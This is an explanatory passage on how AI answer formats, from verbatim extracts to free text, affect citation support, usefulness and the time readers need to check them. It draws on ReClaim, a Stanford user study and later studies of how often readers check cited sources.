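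The one-model version of ReClaim uses the same mask as the two-model version, but it has access to the passages while it writes its claims. It had higher claim recall than the two-model version on ELI5 and ExpertQA, and much lower citation support on all three datasets. Hiding the passages from the second model therefore accounts for a good part of both the better citations and the missing claims in the two-model version, and the mask doesn't seem to be the main reason for its lower recall.

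Xia and colleagues also replaced each of the two trained models in turn with an untrained one. When an untrained model summarised each quotation, citation support on ASQA rose to 94.5%, but the answer score dropped from 53.5 to 33.0. When an untrained model chose the quotations and the trained one wrote the claims, the answer score rose to 57.7 and citation support was 89.6%. On ASQA, therefore, training mattered more for writing claims than for choosing sentences. On ExpertQA, using an untrained model to choose the quotations again gave slightly higher recall and lower citation support than the full system.

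No test isolates the mask's effect equally well. With the mask, ReClaim's quotations matched the source 100% of the time. A prompted version without the mask matched 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the test set, but it also had no special training, which may explain some of the difference. Xia and colleagues did not report results for the trained models with the mask switched off.

In the warranty example, the two-model version of ReClaim could quote S1, S2 and S3 and restate each of them correctly. But in the published procedure the second model doesn't receive the question, so it can't conclude that the warranty excludes the oven unless a quotation mentions that the customer runs a café. Without that conclusion, claim recall would be 75%, no better than that of a verbatim-only answer. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their method has difficulty with conclusions that require several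 steps or sources. Showing the question to the second model would be a simple change to try, and would reveal less than the passages that the one-model version receives.

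## Effects on fluency, usefulness and the time readers need to check

Claim recall measures what an answer contains, but not how well it reads or how long it takes to check. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) studied both by asking people to rate and check answers that ranged from plain extracts to free text.

In an initial survey of 200 people, those who had used both search engines and chatbots tended to prefer search engines for high-stakes questions, such as a personal medical problem. Their reasons included reliability, the variety of sources and knowing where an answer came from. They valued chatbots for convenience and personalised answers. The main experiment examined how far a single answer can offer the benefits of both tools.

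### Five forms, seven systems and 480 questions

The study distinguishes five forms of answer:

- **Extracts:** a list of passages from the sources, each about 1,000 characters long.
- **Quoted answer:** exact quotations joined by as few other words as possible.
- **Paraphrased answer:** the same information as the quotations in different words, with nothing added or left out.
- **Condensed answer** (the study's term is "entailed"): a rewrite that may drop details and draw conclusions, provided that the quotations support all of it.
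- **Free answer** ("abstractive"): a rewrite that may also add claims without a source.

Extracts are verbatim-only answers, and quoted answers are mixed answers with very little free text. Paraphrased and condensed answers resemble claim-and-quote answers, because each sentence links to the quotations that support it.

GPT-4 wrote the quoted answers from relevant extracts, and software matched the quotations to their sources. The researchers generated each answer ten times and kept the version with the fewest words outside quotation marks. GPT-4 then rewrote that version in the three freer forms, so all five forms used the same evidence.

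In one of the other two systems, GPT-4 answered from memory and Google's Vertex service then added citations. The other was Google's Gemini app as it worked in August and September 2024.

The 480 questions came from four sets: ordinary Google searches, requests for similar information in a form suitable for a third-grader (about eight years old), questions that required several steps of reasoning across sources, and consumers' medical questions.

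Thirty-one annotators, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, rated each answer's fluency and usefulness from 1 to 3. They then judged whether the cited sources supported every claim in a sentence, which gives citation coverage, while a timer recorded how long this took. Because people read at different speeds, the researchers compared each annotator only with themselves:

relative checking time = time for a sentence / the same annotator's average time for a sentence from a quoted answer

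### Freer answers were more useful but harder to check

Perceived usefulness was about 200% higher for GPT-4's answers from memory than for the extracts. This percentage probably refers to a rescaled score, because an average on a scale from 1 to 3 can triple only if every rating goes from the lowest to the highest. The annotators rated how useful an answer seemed, without necessarily knowing whether it was correct, so the increase doesn't measure how much readers learned.

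Of the quoted answers that scored below the top mark for fluency, 91.4% received it when paraphrased. Of those that scored below the top mark for usefulness, 65.4% received it when paraphrased and 89.6% when condensed.

The next table shows the citation results. The last two columns use the study's sentence counts, and the final column gives the share of all sentences that had a citation but were not fully supported by it.

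| Form or system | Words per answer | Citation coverage | Cited but not fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts | 236 | complete by design | none by design |
| Quoted | 57 | 90% | 3% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% | 8% |
| Condensed | 33 | 85% | 12% |
| Free | 38 | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-4 from memory, citations added | 34 | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini | 48 | 17% | 13% |

The study reports 15.0% coverage for Gemini. Annotators found Gemini's answers about as useful as the condensed ones, so they evidently did not mind the missing citations when they rated usefulness.

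Coverage of quoted answers was only about five percentage points higher than that of condensed answers. The difference in the last column matters more to readers. Most unsupported sentences in the quoted answers had no citation, which a reader can see immediately. In the condensed answers, 80% of the unsupported sentences had a citation, so a reader had to open and read the cited source to find the problem.

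Checking also took longer as the answers became freer. Paraphrasing a quoted answer increased the checking time per sentence by over 40%. Sentences that GPT-4 wrote from memory took up to three times as long to check as quoted ones, partly because they averaged 3.14 citations each, compared with 1.19 for quoted sentences. But Gemini's sentences had only one citation each and still took longer to check than any of the five forms built from the same quotations. Checking time also rose for sentences that their citations fully supported, so unsupported claims don't explain the whole increase.

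The advantage of quotation is smaller for whole answers, because the condensed answers had only 776 sentences in total, compared with 1,381 for the quoted answers. A condensed sentence could therefore take about 1.8 times as long to check as a quoted one before the whole answer took longer. When Worledge and colleagues timed whole answers in which every sentence had a citation, the condensed and free versions took at least as long as the quoted ones. Paraphrased answers were as long as the quoted answers but no longer matched the source word for word.

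The time saved also depends on whether readers trust the quotations to be exact. Annotators read in their instructions that they could rely on every quotation being word for word, so they only had to check whether it was out of context. A reader who can't rely on this has to compare the wording too. Enforcing exact wording with a mask, by copying or with a strict check therefore helps save time if readers know about it.

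### Why quoted answers disappointed

About a quarter of the quoted answers received less than the top mark for usefulness. Worledge and colleagues sorted the problems with these answers into five groups. One answer could have several problems, so the percentages in each row can add up to more than 100.

| Type of question | Answers below the top mark | Too long | No conclusion | Unsuitable style | Answer in the sources but not quoted | No answer in the sources |
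|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 40 of 131 | 37.5% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| For a third-grader | 39 of 141 | 43.6% | 7.7% | 71.8% | 12.8% | 5.1% |
| Multi-step | 40 of 153 | 62.5% | 52.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Medical | 25 of 129 | 80.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 4.0% | 8.0% |

Length was a common complaint for every type of question. Quoted answers averaged 57 words, compared with 33 for condensed ones, because a quotation includes whatever else its author put in the sentence.

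Most of the missing conclusions were in answers to multi-step questions. One question asked whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, were from the same country. The quoted answer had four quotations. Two identified the first film as Argentine and its director as Enrique Dawi, an Argentine director and screenwriter. The other two did the same for *Joy Division* and its British director, Reg Traviss, and included his date of birth. The answer gave readers the facts they needed to conclude "no" but left out the conclusion. The paraphrased version was even longer and also left it out. The condensed version began with "No" and gave each director's nationality in a single sentence.

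Most of the disappointing answers to questions asked on behalf of a child fell short because their style was unsuitable. Few web pages are written for eight-year-olds, so a system that can only quote has little suitable text to choose from. One answer about the Episcopal Church used the words "bicameral" and "synodical".

The last two columns describe failures of selection or search. When asked who plays Jack's mother in the comedy *30 Rock*, for example, the system quoted a sentence saying that "she had a recurring role" and won an Emmy for it. The actress's name, Elaine Stritch, was in the retrieved text but not in the quotation. The system could have fixed this by quoting a different sentence, without any free text.

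### Three errors in 1,383 quotations

Among 1,383 citations in the quoted answers, Worledge and colleagues found only three that didn't support any part of the sentence they accompanied. All three took a quotation out of context. In one answer about the Indian constitution, the system quoted the statement that the right to property is a legal but not a fundamental right. The source was an exam question that listed this statement for students to judge, so it didn't assert that it was true.

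The error rate was 0.2%, compared with 2.3% for condensed answers, 11.5% for Gemini and 17.6% for GPT-4 with citations added afterwards. Claims in the condensed answers were usually more specific than their sources. Systems that looked for citations after writing the answer often picked a source that shared keywords with the sentence but didn't support it.

This low rate doesn't contradict the much higher one that Zhang, Wan and Bansal found for news summaries made of copied text, because they looked for anything misleading in a whole summary. In the Stanford test, annotators only judged whether each source supported at least one claim, and they could read the text around the quotation.

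### What the Stanford results leave open

The experiment compared different forms of answer and did not test ways of enforcing them. The quoted answers came from prompting GPT-4 and matching strings, without a token mask, and 18% of their words were outside the quotations. A mask could therefore make a similar answer more reliable without making it shorter or more conclusive.

The freer versions were rewrites of quoted answers, so they stayed closer to the evidence than an ordinary chatbot's answers would. Gaps in the search also affected them. All five forms declined 44 of 300 sampled questions that relied on web search, and none of 300 that came with suitable sources.

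The experiment dates from 2024, and current models write better and copy more accurately than GPT-4 did. But some disadvantages of quotation don't depend on the model. No model can find a sentence suitable for a child if the sources contain none. The clinical test by Zhang and colleagues showed that newer models haven't solved the problem of partial support.

The annotators were also paid to check every sentence. Worledge and colleagues did not test whether citations help ordinary readers notice false answers, and they point out that readers may not check thoroughly when checking takes a long time.

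### How often readers check

Outside such experiments, most people don't check the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyses one month of web browsing by a representative panel of 900 people in the United States. When they visited a results page with an AI Overview, Google's generated summary above the search results, they clicked on a source cited in the summary only about 1% of the time.

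Click rates can be low even when people have a reason to question the answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of the answers, without mentioning the references. With ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, participants hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including with systems whose references were poor.

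The students hovered more often than they clicked, which favours showing the quotation directly in the answer, where readers need to do neither. Mouse movements can't show whether anyone reads the quotation, though. The study was small and used chatbots from July 2025.

In the experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants looked at the source in 24 of 96 cases when an answer had one citation, and more often when it had five. Participants who checked more also reported less trust in the answers. This is a correlation, so checking may have reduced their trust, or distrustful people may have checked more.

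### Whether faster checking is better checking

Later experiments are consistent with the Stanford finding that evidence close to the claim saves effort. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested coloured highlights that link facts in an answer to the same facts in the question or passage. They gave 63 students ten answers each to arithmetic and reading questions, with up to two minutes to decide whether each was correct. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Each student saw either only highlighted answers or only plain ones.

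| Measure | Plain answers | Highlighted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Correct answers that students accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers that students caught | 72.2% | 54.8% |

The highlights saved about a quarter of the time, but they also made wrong answers more convincing. Whether they improve decisions overall depends on p, the share of the model's answers that are correct. Highlights add 5.7 percentage points on correct answers and cost 17.4 on wrong ones, so the two effects cancel out when

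5.7 × p = 17.4 × (1 − p), which gives p ≈ 75%

Above this level, readers with highlights make more correct decisions in total but still miss more errors. If 50 out of 1,000 answers were wrong, readers would accept about 23 of them with highlights and 14 without. For a doctor or lawyer, the additional nine errors could matter more than the time saved. A quotation beside a claim could reassure readers in the same way, though the size of the effect may differ because the highlights were not quotations from retrieved documents. Worledge and colleagues measured how long checking took, which can't show whether readers missed more errors.

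More detailed evidence doesn't necessarily change what people do either. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers to correct two model-written drafts of about 300 words each, using papers about missions to Mars. In one condition, clicking a citation showed the exact source text. In the other, the PaperTrail interface split the answers and papers into individual claims, matched them, and marked claims in the answers that lacked support and claims in the papers that the answers had left out.

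With PaperTrail, trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, and usability from 5.05 to 4.48. But participants kept about as much of the model's text as they did in the simpler condition, which showed them source text. The similarity between the draft and the final version was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 in the simpler condition, where 1 means no changes. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the interface in a session of about 20 minutes left participants little attention for editing. Because participants had exact source text in the simpler condition, the comparison doesn't show that such text is useless.

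Showing readers less evidence at a time seems to work better. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had five computer science students judge 100 claims. The students either saw a fixed selection of evidence sentences or read the sentences in order of usefulness and stopped when they had read enough.

| Measure | Fixed selection | Ranked sentences |
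|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 74% | 94% |
| Undecided | 23% | 5% |
| Sentences read per claim | 3.85 | 2.48 |

The fixed selection often lacked a necessary sentence, but readers of the ranked list could continue to the next sentence. On average, 1.88 sentences were enough to decide, and readers of the ranked list read only slightly more than they needed. Five participants are too few to rely on the exact figures, but the method is easy to apply to quotations. The café owner would see S3 first, because it settles the question, and could then open S1 and S2.

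None of these later studies directly compares quoted with paraphrased answers, so the Stanford experiment is the only source for the 40% difference in checking time.

### Which form suits which use

The form Worledge and colleagues recommend depends on how serious an error would be and whether the source text already suits the reader.

| Situation | Recommended form | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes, source text suits the reader | extracts or quoted answer | finding legal documents, reading patient histories |
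| High stakes, source text needs rewriting | paraphrased or condensed answer | writing clinical notes, simplifying contracts |
| Low stakes, source text needs rewriting | free answer | brainstorming, creative writing |

Quotation suits legal search because lawyers need the exact wording and can draw their own conclusions. The remaining risk is that a real passage does not support the point it is quoted for. Using another model to check for this is unreliable. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), leading models accepted 40% to 63% of citations to authorities that discussed the right topic but did not support the claim. A legal search tool should therefore open the judgment at the quoted passage and let the lawyer decide whether it supports the claim.

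The recommendation for patient histories is plausible but less well tested. In the Stanford experiment, quoted answers to medical questions did best, with only 19% below the top mark. But the annotators weren't clinicians, and the sources were health articles written for the public, not hospital records full of abbreviations. Length was a problem in 80% of the disappointing answers. One answer about how often to test blood sugar contained nine quotations, and several explained how to use the testing device. Ranking the quotations and hiding the less important ones would shorten such an answer without rewording it.

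Plain-language explanations need rewriting, which can change the meaning, as the Stanford examples show. The condensed answer about the Episcopal Church told the child that its members "make sure everyone agrees", but the quotation cited for this refers only to an emphasis on shared authority, not agreement. A claim-and-quote answer suits this use better than a paraphrase alone, because the child can read the simple sentence and a parent or teacher can compare it with the original. The same applies to a patient who receives a simplified medical record, although an expert should check the simplification first.

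For multi-step questions, the study favours condensed answers because quotations alone often don't state the conclusion. But a condensed answer mixes facts with reasoning, so the reader has to separate them to check either.

### Adding one free sentence

Worledge and colleagues also suggest mixing forms within one answer, with quotations for the important points and freer text for the rest. For multi-step questions, the smallest such mixture is a set of quotations followed by one conclusion, marked as the model's own:

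For example, a model could quote three source sentences: "The warranty covers parts for two years." "The warranty covers labour for one year." "Neither period applies to commercial use." It could then conclude in its own words that the warranty does not cover your café's oven.

The quotations still come word for word from the warranty, and claim recall rises from 75% to 100%. The owner also knows which sentence to question.

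The Stanford failure rates allow a rough estimate of how much adding a correct conclusion would help. Of the 40 disappointing answers to multi-step questions, 21 lacked a conclusion. Judging by the overlap between categories, at most eight of these also had another problem. Adding a correct conclusion would therefore have fixed between 13 and 21 answers, reducing the share below the top mark from 26% to between 12% and 18%. It would not help answers that were too long, and would do little to improve explanations for a child.

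The conclusion adds only a limited amount of checking time. Suppose a quoted sentence takes one unit of time to check and a free sentence takes three, the highest ratio in the study. The three quotations and the conclusion, which is a free sentence, then take six units, compared with twelve for four free sentences. The owner also doesn't have to work out the conclusion alone, and the Stanford timings don't include the time this saves.

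A builder can enforce this format with the same kind of decoder. The model starts by copying whole source sentences. When it writes a marker for the conclusion, the decoder lets it write freely until the next line break, then ends the answer. Ending at the first full stop would be worse, because it would cut off a conclusion that begins with "No." The model should also be able to conclude that the quotations don't settle the question. Software should add the label, because the model might omit it.

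If the model writes the quotations first, it can base the conclusion on them. The software can still display the conclusion at the top, which is more convenient, but readers who check as rarely as those in the later studies may then skip the quotations. A builder can test both layouts by showing volunteers some answers that put a false conclusion, such as "The warranty covers your café's oven", next to the same three quotations, and counting how many volunteers notice the error.
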